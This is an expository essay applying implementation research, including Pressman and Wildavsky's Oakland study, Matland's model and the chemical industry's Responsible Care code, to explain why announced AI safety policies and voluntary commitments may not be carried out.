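# Why Announced AI Safety Policies and Voluntary Commitments May Fail in Implementation

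## What implementation research studies

Implementation research is a branch of political science that studies what happens to a policy after it is announced or enacted. The field emerged in the United States in the early 1970s, when scholars examined the anti-poverty and education programmes of the previous decade and became pessimistic about whether governments could carry out their own plans. Later work covered other areas, including pollution control, universities and job training. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have announced many measures to make AI safe. Some are statutes, but many are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires anyone to make or keep. Some of these measures took effect roughly as written, while others were delayed, altered or never carried out.

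### Policy, performance and impact

Announcing a policy, producing something under it and changing how people behave are separate achievements. A ministry can publish guidance that nobody reads, and a company can appoint a safety committee and ignore its advice. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975), in *The Policy Implementation Process*, built their model on this separation. They defined "policy" as the formal statement of goals, "performance" as the service that officials actually deliver, and "impact" as the effect on the problem. They warned that good performance does not guarantee impact, because the policy itself may be ill-conceived. An AI testing institute could open on schedule, hire well and test every model it receives, and still leave the models as dangerous as before if it tests for the wrong things.

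Van Meter and Van Horn hold that implementation begins only once a legislature has passed a law and committed funds, or a court has ruled. They took the reasoning, "You can't finish what you haven't started," from Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1973 book on a federal programme in Oakland, California, is the field's usual starting point. This rule suits statutes, but it would exclude most promises about AI, which never pass through a legislature and seldom come with a budget. It is more useful here to define implementation as everything people do to carry out a policy after it is announced or enacted. The implementation gap is the difference between what was set out in the policy and what happened.

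Sandfort's *Theoretical foundations and design principles to improve policy and program implementation* cites a review of more than 500 quantitative studies in which programmes had effects two to three times as large when staff carried them out carefully. That literature comes from fields such as education and community psychology, so the multiplier is not a valid estimate for AI regulation.

### Four causes of the gap

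A delegation chain is the series of bodies through which a policy passes from those who announce it to those who must act. Every link has a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that has its own interests and whose actions the principal cannot fully see. A parliament relies on a ministry, the ministry on a regulator, and the regulator on companies that report to it. Inside a company, the board relies on executives and the executives on engineers. Long chains also require more clearances. A clearance is one actor's consent, which a policy needs before it can move to its next step. Each additional clearance lowers the odds that everyone consents, even when every actor is friendly to the policy.

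*Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research* (Sabatier, 1986) reports that California's coastal commissions of the 1970s were better at protecting scenic views than at giving the public access to beaches. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect views, but they needed the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies to provide access. The same officials worked under the same law on both tasks, so a lack of commitment does not easily explain the difference. Access may also have cost more, which could explain part of the difference.

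The second cause is a lack of capacity, meaning the staff, money, skills, access and legal powers that a body needs to do its task. Access matters especially in AI because the models that a government wants to examine usually sit on a company's servers. Legal powers are often missing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. Almost every body responsible for evaluating AI models in those jurisdictions had no power to act on what it found.

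An unfunded mandate is a duty placed on a body without the money or staff to fulfil it. It is worth distinguishing from other causes of missing capacity because somebody chose it. A regulator may lack AI specialists simply because few exist and companies pay them more, but under an unfunded mandate, a legislature or president has added a task without increasing the budget. The body then takes people from other work or does the minimum that will pass as compliance.

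Finally, implementation research studies symbolic policy, whose main effect is to show concern and which makes little provision for changing conduct. The classic account is the political scientist Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), which argues that much regulation reassures a worried but unorganised public, while the organised interests it supposedly restrains keep most of what they had. Policymakers need not be cynical to produce such policy. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics in the Health Policy*, a commentary on how health policy comes about, describes policymakers who court rival groups and therefore settle on vague wording or leave out an effective element because it would provoke opposition. Sometimes they choose a measure mainly because it shows them addressing the problem.

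In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt formal structures because the world around them expects it, then shield their daily work from those structures. Sociologists call this decoupling. A company has decoupled if it publishes a risk policy and names an officer to run it, but releases products exactly as before. Even a seriously meant law can end in decoupling in the organisations that must carry it out, and loose wording makes that easier. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of American state AI policy, cites Lauren Edelman's work on how organisations themselves gave ambiguous civil rights law its working meaning.

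The causes overlap, and outsiders easily mistake one for another. An evaluation body may lack enforcement powers because of a compromise during drafting, or because its founders never wanted it to have them. The founders' actions after the weakness became known are usually better evidence of the reason than the founding text.

### From the top and from the street

Top-down studies begin with a decision, usually a statute, and ask how far officials and target groups did what it required, and why. Sabatier had built a leading framework of this kind with his colleague Daniel Mazmanian, and he headed his own review of it "a not entirely disinterested evaluation". The framework named six conditions for success:

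- clear and consistent objectives
- a sound theory of how the measure will produce its effect
- a legal structure that makes compliance likely, with few points at which somebody can block progress
- committed and skilful officials
- lasting support from interest groups and political superiors
- no economic or social upheaval that undercuts the rest

After about two dozen applications of the framework, Sabatier called its emphasis on the first condition, clear and consistent objectives, a mistake. Hardly any programme had such objectives, either at the outset or a decade later. Support from the agency that had to do the work was the condition that mattered most consistently.

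Bottom-up studies start by identifying the people who deal with a problem locally. The researcher asks about their goals and contacts, and only then asks what difference any government programme made. In one such study, Kenneth Hanf concluded that energy policy and fuel prices had done more for pollution control in Dutch firms than the pollution programmes had. A researcher who began with the pollution statute would probably have credited the statute. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI policy, since a developer that tests its models after promising to do so might have tested them anyway because its customers insist on it.

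Michael Lipsky, the best-known figure of this school, wrote in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* about schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and legal services offices, whose workers meet the public directly and have wide discretion over who receives a benefit or a penalty. In his view, policy is largely what these workers do. Chang and Brewer (2022) read him as saying that discretion is inevitable and comes more from coping with administrative dilemmas than from officials' private preferences. People who carry out AI policy also have discretion. An engineer decides whether a test result is worrying enough to report, and a procurement officer decides whether a piece of software counts as AI.

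Bottom-up researchers therefore regard some departures from plan as sensible. Policymakers write a policy before they know the conditions in which others will apply it, and the people applying it often know more. If a required safety test turns out to measure nothing useful, an engineer who replaces it departs from the plan but improves the policy. However, anyone who would rather not comply can give the same justification. Sabatier added that researchers who treat a policy as just a series of local adjustments have no original decision left to evaluate. He also thought the bottom-up school underrated how much central policymakers influence the people who carry out their policies. The framers of California's coastal law had distributed appointments so that officials sympathetic to conservation would hold most of the posts, and a study that began with those officials would have taken their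 sympathies as given.

How successful a policy looks also depends on when researchers evaluate it. An American programme of extra teaching for disadvantaged children and a set of new technical institutes in France both looked like failures early on, but looked better after ten years, once their supporters had learned from the first results. Sabatier considered the usual evaluation period of four to six years too short. Most AI safety policies are newer than that, so harsh judgements of them may be premature. But researchers cannot wait a decade to evaluate a promise about one generation of AI models, because developers replace the models within months.

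### Matland's model

In 1995 the political scientist Richard Matland tried to reconcile the two schools by asking when each is right. His answer depends on two properties of a policy, its ambiguity and the conflict over it. A policy is ambiguous when its goals, or the means of reaching them, are vague. Conflict exists when more than one organisation sees its interests at stake and their views clash. *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, a study of drug-safety rules, uses his definition of conflict. Each property can be high or low, which gives four kinds of implementation. The examples in the table come from *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, a review of research on health and social policy.

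| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's name | What mostly decides the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Resources | Eradicating smallpox |
| Low | High | Political | Power | Public transit |
| High | Low | Experimental | Local conditions and people | Head Start, a US programme for young children |
| High | High | Symbolic | Strength of local coalitions | Youth employment agencies |

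In December 2020 the US government required federal agencies to list the AI systems they use. These inventories fit the administrative cell because few people object to making a list and the task is fairly clear. Gaikwad and colleagues note that the requirement remained in place after a change of administration. New White House instructions in April 2025 kept the inventories but dropped the duty to tell people that an agency had used AI on them.

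Colorado's AI Act is closer to the political cell. The state passed it in 2024 and gave developers and users of AI fairly specific duties in decisions such as hiring and lending. Technology companies understood these duties well enough but fought the law. The legislature postponed it, and the state replaced it in May 2026.

AI literacy is a good example of experimental implementation. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, found some government activity to teach people about AI in 106 of 135 countries. Hardly anyone opposes AI literacy or has defined it, so its content depends on who runs the course. *Walking the tightrope*, a study of a vague and uncontested Swedish policy on social care, also classifies that policy as experimental implementation and predicts the same variation from site to site.

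National promises to protect workers as AI spreads come closest to the symbolic cell. Most people can accept the wording, but unions and employers want different things from it, and Adams and colleagues found that few countries address the right to organise or bargain over AI at work. Such a promise may lead to rules where unions are strong and to a working group elsewhere. Despite the label, symbolic implementation in Matland's sense can still lead to action, and the outcome depends on who organises locally. *Policies that Succeed and Programs that Fail* (Zahariadis and Exadaktylos, 2016) distinguishes his two high-conflict cells by what settles the conflict, which is political power when goals are clear and local coalitions when they are vague.

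The model is better at classifying cases than at predicting their outcomes. Deciding which cell a policy belongs in takes judgement, and the policy can change cells as regulators fill in its details or opponents notice it. Sabatier later wrote that theoretical work on implementation had essentially stopped in the late 1980s, and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, did not appear to have succeeded. The field also has no settled list of remedies. O'Toole (1986) reviewed its practical advice in *Policy Recommendations for Multi-Actor Implementation* and found little that was well developed and a number of proposals that contradicted each other.

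### Five questions and five results

Implementation research identifies things to look for, and five questions cover them. The questions apply to a company's promise as well as to a statute.

1. Whose consent does the policy need?
2. Who pays for the work, and who staffs it?
3. What exactly does the wording require?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows from failure?

Checking the wording of a commitment protects whoever made it as well as the public. Critics faulted Britain's Open University for failing working-class students, and Sabatier used the case to show how people judge a programme by aims they wrongly think it has. Speeches about AI safety likewise tend to contain bigger promises than the documents behind them. When a commitment isn't met, much depends on who can do something about it. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish a duty that an agency owes its superiors from a right that an affected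 person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for the state's own use of AI directs agencies to notify people whom a system may affect, but it also declares that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who isn't notified has no claim under it.

The answers help explain why a policy is carried out, delayed, carried out in form only, revised or withdrawn. "In form only" means that the document or office exists but practice has not changed, which is how decoupling looks from outside. Revision and withdrawal need more careful interpretation because they can have causes unrelated to weak implementation. A new government may openly oppose the policy, or a company may learn that its promise was unwise. When a government or company openly rewrites a commitment and gives reasons that hold up, implementation research adds little. It is more useful when the text still stands but nobody acts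 on it, or when the revision comes just as keeping the promise is about to require a sacrifice.

### How far government frameworks reach into practice

The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, published by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is the broadest attempt to measure the gap between AI commitments and their implementation. Researchers in 135 countries gathered evidence covering November 2023 to September 2025. In each of 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, public procurement and safety, they looked for a government framework and then for any government action that matched it. They found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 countries. Where a framework existed, they found evidence of implementation in 55 percent of cases overall and 45 percent in the Global South, the index's term for developing economies.

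The 55 percent figure rests on a lenient standard, since a single training workshop can count as implementation. Training was the most common activity, with 70 countries offering courses or workshops, while 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. But the index counts only evidence that the public can verify, so it misses work that governments do not make public. It also measures activity, which is performance in Van Meter and Van Horn's sense, and does not test whether any company or agency behaves differently as a result.

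The index counts frameworks and activities, and its scores are compatible with different explanations of why a country scores low. Two of its forewords disagree on this. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme attributes low scores in developing countries to structural conditions, including shortages of money, infrastructure and technical skill. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, considers that explanation inadequate. He points to the weak bargaining position of countries that depend on foreign technology, and to the comfort that a published framework gives: "Recognition begins to stand in for remedy." His explanation comes close to Murray Edelman's account of symbolic reassurance.

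Studies based only on documents are more limited. Schwab and colleagues found that 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are in binding law, which helps describe what the rules require but does not show whether companies obey the binding provisions or whether some follow the voluntary ones closely. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 documents from 19 states and also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council, five before it released its plan in July 2026 and four after. The interviews showed how far limited knowledge, staff and time had shaped decisions, which a published plan rarely shows. However, nine members is a small sample, and they were describing their own work.

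## The Oakland jobs programme and the arithmetic of approvals

In 1965 the US Congress created the Economic Development Administration (EDA) within the Department of Commerce to help places with persistently high unemployment. The EDA soon committed more than $20 million to Oakland, California, hoping to find work for the long-term unemployed. Several years later, few of them had found jobs through the programme. In *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984), Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that this was because the programme had needed too many separate agreements, and they used a simple probability model to show how quickly such agreements reduce the chance of success.

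### The plan

EDA chose Oakland partly out of fear of unrest. After riots broke out in the Watts district of Los Angeles in August 1965, many officials expected Oakland to be next. The city also looked able to use the money well. In a review titled *Implementation*, Wicker (1973), who had lived in Oakland for twenty years, described a competent city manager, a nonpartisan council and a port known worldwide for handling containers. He recalled that the city had already given EDA detailed plans for public works.

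In 1966 EDA had about $23 million available for Oakland and announced that its projects would produce 3,000 jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky followed one project most closely, an aircraft maintenance hangar. EDA would fund the Port of Oakland, a local public agency, to build the hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private airline. In return, World would hire unemployed local people, first for construction and later for maintenance. Most of them lacked the skills to service aircraft, so EDA and World would also arrange training.

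The jobs therefore depended on several steps in sequence, and EDA controlled only the money. The Port had to build, World had to expand, somebody had to run a course, and World had to hire the people who completed it.

### How the programme stalled

The training course needed approval from World, EDA, California's employment department and several units of the federal Department of Labor and Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). They reviewed and negotiated the plan for nearly two years. In 1968 HEW vetoed it, World withdrew, and the course never opened.

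The hangar went no better. EDA wanted the right to take money back if World failed to hire as agreed, but World would accept only a written hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked EDA to pay the difference. EDA used the request to press World again on hiring and did not refuse the money until early 1969. Around that time, World withdrew its hiring plan and offered one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. The Port did not award contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971, five years after EDA announced the jobs.

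The programme's problems looked unlikely at the start. O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland* that the money was in place, local organisations seemed well disposed and there appeared to be little conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky called the causes "prosaic and everyday", and found no saboteur or scandal. Participants had to obtain many approvals and maintain each agreement while they sought the next.

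People who agree on an aim may still disagree about its urgency. *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy* (Miernyk, 1977) notes that EDA set up a special task force of mostly young staff to speed up the Oakland work. The agency's Washington staff apparently did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and Miernyk saw no evidence that the task force sped anything up.

"General agreement" also hid a conflict of interest. World wanted a hangar and EDA wanted jobs for the unemployed, and they could agree on the project as long as nobody asked what would happen if World got its hangar and hired other people. In Matland's terms, a policy that looked administrative was partly political. Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the plan's economics. EDA subsidised buildings in the hope that jobs would follow, when it could have paid employers for each unemployed person they hired.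 An employer who hired nobody would then have received nothing, and EDA would have had much less to negotiate in advance.

### The dispute over the results

By Pressman and Wildavsky's account, EDA had spent roughly $10 million after about six years, and the projects had created fewer than 100 jobs, only some of which went to the long-term unemployed. Other accounts differ. EDA's own representative in Oakland published a book in 1968 that, according to Wicker, presented the programme as a major success. Miernyk, using EDA's records, put spending at more than $26 million on 53 projects by the end of 1972. That total covers a later date and may include projects outside the original plan, but it is still hard to reconcile with $10 million.

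The strongest challenge came from Oakland's mayor, John Reading, after the *New York Times* reviewed the book favourably. He wrote to the newspaper that, according to the Port, a new marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them held by minority workers. If he was right, the programme had exceeded its target.

Miernyk found the dispute hard to settle because the regular employment statistics covered five counties. Unemployment there rose from 5.0 to 5.7 percent between 1965 and 1972, which shows almost nothing about one city's projects. The mayor's figure also does not show how many of the workers had been unemployed, or how many of the jobs would have existed without EDA, given that the port was already known for its container business. It does weaken the claim that the whole programme produced almost nothing. The evidence of failure is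 much firmer for the hangar and the training course, whose delays the mayor's figures do not cover.

### The model

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances that the programme needed. Suppose each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the first two both succeed is p × p, or p², and the probability that all n succeed is pⁿ.

A programme that needs 70 clearances can easily fail even when every actor is cooperative. If each actor consents with a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting all 70 consents is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49. That chance falls to about 0.03 if the individual probability is 0.95, to 0.0006 if it is 0.90, and to one in six million if it is 0.80.

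Under the same formula, a programme's chance of success falls below one half at the fourteenth clearance if each has a 0.95 probability of approval, and at the seventh if each has a probability of 0.90. This is the reasoning behind the book's subtitle, which calls it amazing that federal programmes work at all.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody measured. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 makes success about eighteen times as likely, and few observers could tell those two levels of goodwill apart. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, reviewed the evidence for the probabilities and concluded that they had no empirical basis. The number of clearances is also uncertain, because a researcher could count a federal department's consent as one clearance or count each office that had to sign. The model is useful for explaining why many small risks add up to a large one, but it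 can't be used to forecast whether a particular programme will succeed.

### Delay

Pressman and Wildavsky treated delay as a separate problem because a programme can obtain every consent and still arrive too late. In their account, delay grows with the number of decisions and the number of participants in each, and also depends on how strongly the participants feel. An official who mildly favours a project may put it off for more pressing work, and an opponent who cannot block it may still be able to ask for another review.

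If 70 clearances must come one after another and each takes three weeks, the process takes 210 weeks, or about four years, even if none is refused. If officials can consider several at once, the total falls sharply, so the delay depends on whether they handle clearances one at a time as well as on how many there are.

Delay can also undo approvals a sponsor has already won. Prices rise, officials change jobs and companies revise their plans. By the time the Port asked for its extra $5 million, the project had changed since EDA approved it in 1966, and the parties had to reopen questions they had supposedly settled.

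### Bowen's reply

In 1982 Elinor Bowen also used probability theory, but reached a more hopeful conclusion. Under the formula pⁿ, every refusal is final, but sponsors of real programmes often revise a proposal and try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At p = 0.8, allowing three tries raises the chance of obtaining a single clearance to 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992. The chance of obtaining all 70 is then 0.992⁷⁰, or about 0.57, compared with close to zero when each clearance gets one try. The table gives the chance of obtaining all 70 clearances at different levels of goodwill.

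| Chance that one try succeeds | One try each | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

At p = 0.8, a sponsor who allows up to three tries for each of the 70 clearances will make about 87 requests on average, only 17 more than the minimum. But at three weeks per request, those 17 add almost a year.

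Retrying works this well only if the tries are independent, and often they are not. A busy or hesitant official may agree on a later try, but a department that rejects a plan on principle will probably reject it again next month. If there is a 2 percent chance at each clearance that the actor will never consent, the chance of obtaining all 70 cannot exceed 0.98⁷⁰, or about 0.24, even with unlimited tries.

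Bowen also considered packaging, in which a sponsor combines several clearances into one decision. If 70 separate clearances each have a 0.95 chance of approval, the chance that all of them succeed is about 0.03. Grouping them into ten packages, each with the same 0.95 chance, raises it to about 0.60. This gain depends on each package being as acceptable as a single item was before. If an official examines the seven items in a package separately and rejects the whole package over any one of them, the chance of complete success stays at about 0.03. Packaging helps most when an actor will accept something unwelcome in exchange for something it wants. It can also backfire. In Oakland, EDA tied the Port's request for money to its dispute with World over hiring and made no progress on either.

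Early agreements can make later ones more likely, an effect Bowen called a bandwagon. The independence assumption rules this out, so allowing for it requires giving each clearance a conditional probability, meaning its chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the first ten actors each consent with probability 0.95, and their support raises that probability to 0.995 for each of the other 60, the chance of full agreement is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.995⁶⁰, or about 0.44. A sponsor therefore has good reason to begin with actors whom others respect or follow.

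Bowen's last tactic was to reduce the policy so that it needs fewer clearances. If the chance of getting each clearance is 0.95, the chance of success is about 0.36 with 20 clearances, compared with 0.03 with 70. But sponsors can cut the wrong part. EDA would have avoided many negotiations by abandoning the training course, but the unemployed would then have had little chance of getting the maintenance jobs.

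### What the formula leaves out

The formula allows only complete success or complete failure, but most programmes finish somewhere between the two. Miernyk reports that even Pressman and Wildavsky made an exception for one small Oakland project, the West Oakland Health Center. When a policy consists of separate projects, a refusal may stop one without harming the rest. The multiplication applies in full only where every consent is essential to the same result.

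Bargaining creates a different problem, because participants often get agreement by changing what they are asking for. EDA secured World's agreement by giving up its right to reclaim the money. In the model this counts as a successful clearance, although it removed the main protection for the programme's purpose. A policy could pass all 70 clearances this way and end up as a subsidy for an airline. Later editions of *Implementation* added chapters that treat implementation as evolution and mutual adaptation, which brought the book closer to bottom-up research.

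The formula also gives every actor the same weight, but some can end a project, some can only slow it down, and others can be bypassed. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had a veto over the training course, and World could threaten to leave because EDA had no other airline ready to take the hangar. Someone studying a programme would often learn more by identifying the two or three actors with a veto and asking what each would accept than by counting clearances.

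Alexander concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on each other, which reverses the usual lesson that more participants mean more trouble. Two agencies that need each other's help on many matters have a reason to settle a disagreement over one of them, but EDA and World had no such relationship.

### The early studies and their failures

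Most early implementation studies followed a single government decision in detail, and nearly all the researchers came away pessimistic. Harvey Sapolsky's 1972 study of the Polaris missile programme, which succeeded, was a rare exception. Researchers tended to choose programmes that had gone badly, since failures need explaining and make better stories. Finding that every failed programme needed many clearances doesn't show that the clearances caused the failures, because successful programmes may have needed just as many.

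The Oakland research was less exposed to this problem than most. *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, an essay about the research behind the book, describes a wider partnership between Berkeley scholars and the city that produced at least six volumes. According to Wicker, the authors had worked on it since 1965 and later extended their work to EDA, with hundreds of interviews over four years. They were therefore studying Oakland before anyone knew how the programme would turn out. But the case became famous because it failed, and O'Toole observes that the authors fitted their theory to the story afterwards. Because the theory was built from one case, it needs to be tested on others.

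Miernyk reports that by June 1973 EDA had committed money to more than 6,600 projects across the country, about 3,000 of them public works. If a typical project had needed 70 independent consents, each with a 0.95 chance of being given, only about 180 of the 6,600 would have got through. The comparison is loose because committing money to a project doesn't mean finishing it, but most of EDA's work must have been easier to agree on than the hangar was. By Miernyk's classification, almost 79 percent of EDA's public works spending went on local amenities, such as many water and sewer systems, that had no link to a particular business and so didn't need an airline's hiring plan.

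That contrast partly supports Pressman and Wildavsky, since the simpler projects seem to have moved more easily. It also shows how unusual Oakland was. EDA had chosen a place with severe unemployment, people who lacked the skills for the planned jobs, and a private partner with other priorities. Miernyk thought the chance of success was low from the beginning, and some of the failure was probably due to the choice of Oakland rather than the number of approvals.

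### Applying the model to later cases

The model is most useful for comparing policies. If two policies have similar support and funding, the one that needs fewer approvals should be carried out sooner and more completely. California's coastal commissions, which have a weaker record on public access than on protecting views, fit this pattern. The European Union's AI Act is carried out through 27 national governments, so it should face more delay than a rule that one agency can apply itself, although one late government need not hold up the other 26.

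A company that promises to do something with its own staff and money needs few outside approvals. If it doesn't keep the promise, a long chain of approvals is unlikely to be the main reason. Lack of capacity, a conflict with its commercial interests and a change of mind are more plausible explanations. The company may still need several internal teams to agree, but outsiders rarely see those negotiations.

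Repeated attempts require a sponsor with the time, authority and desire to return after a refusal, so Bowen's reply also implies that a policy with such a sponsor should survive setbacks that would end another. To test this, researchers can look at who reopened the matter after the first serious refusal or missed deadline, what they offered, and whether they were still in the job when the answer came.

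## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code

Responsible Care is a code of conduct that the main trade association of the US chemical industry adopted in 1989. Members promised to run their own plants more cleanly and safely, so they needed few of the outside approvals that delayed the Oakland programme. Many American chemical companies never joined, and the government collected emissions figures from members and non-members alike, so researchers could compare the two groups. The record on AI commitments has no such comparison.

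### Why the industry wrote a code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry's reputation, already poor, got worse. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company with a good record could do little by itself to protect its reputation.

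The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt Responsible Care. Trade associations seldom do this. Jennifer Nash observes that they have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The code had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. It specified which procedures and staff companies should have, but set no emissions targets. For example, members had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each decided how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

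Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had removed none. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish each other, partly explains this restraint.

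### Free riding and adverse selection

When the public judges an industry as a whole, every company benefits from the good conduct of the others. A company free rides if it enjoys that benefit without paying for any of it. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $1 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $5 million, shared equally. In an industry of 100 companies, the company that pays gets back only $50,000, so it loses money. In an industry of four, it gets back $1.25 million and has reason to act even if the other three do nothing.

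A code without checks has a second problem, adverse selection, in which the companies most eager to join are the ones its sponsors least want. A company with high emissions gains the most from membership, because it makes the company look like its cleaner competitors. After joining, the company may also relax its efforts, because critics now watch it less closely. *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care for Australia's Criminology Research Council, concluded that most companies' willingness to comply may depend on someone forcing compliance on the few that would otherwise free ride.

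Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tested whether chemical companies shared a reputation. They found that an accident at one company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. The industry therefore seems to have got the protection it wanted. But a code can protect an industry's reputation without changing how its plants operate, and only emissions or accident records can show whether the plants have changed.

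### Members against non-members

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants above a certain size must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

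King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity because pounds of emissions are a poor measure of harm. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated a typical plant's emissions for each branch of the industry and each year as E* = a + b·s + c·s², where s is the number of employees. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus E*, adjusted so that plants in different branches are comparable. A positive figure means the plant is dirtier than is typical for its size and products.

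Membership in 1990 showed signs of adverse selection: companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to belong, as were companies in dirtier branches of the industry. Larger and better-known companies also joined more often, so a shortage of money or staff is an unlikely explanation for what followed.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.80, so it would have added up to about a third of a standard deviation over six years. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That estimate depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Together, the results give no sign that membership sped up improvement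 and only weak evidence that it slowed it.

Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Without this comparison, people could have credited the code for members' progress, because the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good that would make it look worse in a comparison of the two groups.

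### Correcting for the choice to join

Companies chose whether to join, and whatever influenced that choice may also have affected their pollution. The code would seem less effective than it was if companies joined to get help with pollution that was unusually hard to reduce, and more effective than it was if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined for the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using instrumental variables, which here are factors that affect whether a company joins but have no other effect on pollution at the plant under study. Because a company joins as a whole, conditions at its other plants can serve as instrumental variables. In their example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow Chemical more likely to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but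 the pressure would not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. They also used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. In effect, they used these factors to estimate how likely each plant was to be in the programme, then tested whether that likelihood was associated with higher or lower pollution.

The method fails if a company that learns to cut pollution in New Jersey uses the same technique in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested for this statistically and found no evidence of a problem, though they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

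A draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 included a simple comparison in which members emitted about 20 percent more air pollution per employee than similar non-members. After correcting for which companies had joined, the difference fell to between 3 and 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, the corrected estimate was much larger, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so that increase would cancel roughly four years of progress.

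The estimate changes so much between versions that its exact size is unreliable. But neither version shows that the code led the average member to cut pollution, and King and Lenox had reached the same conclusion with a different method.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also cite Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. The emissions results fit that account. They also look like decoupling, since members adopted the code and sent in their reports but did not pollute less than comparable companies. However, the results would look much the same if the association had been sincere but lacked the means to make its members comply.

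### Fewer accidents

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again with instrumental variables, and estimated a reduction of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

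The difference may arise because a company suffers much of the harm from its own accidents. An explosion can injure its workers, stop production and put its name in the news, whereas legal emissions mostly harm other people and attract little notice. Members may have followed the safety codes out of self-interest, and learned how to do so from the association's meetings and manuals. Responsible Care was therefore more than symbolic, even if its promise on pollution had little effect.

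### Outside certification

Criticism led to changes. The association introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996 and announced an overhaul in 2002. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie, the programme's vice president, answered Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. Certification by independent auditors became mandatory from 2005. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

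Later studies do not show that certification achieved much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents.

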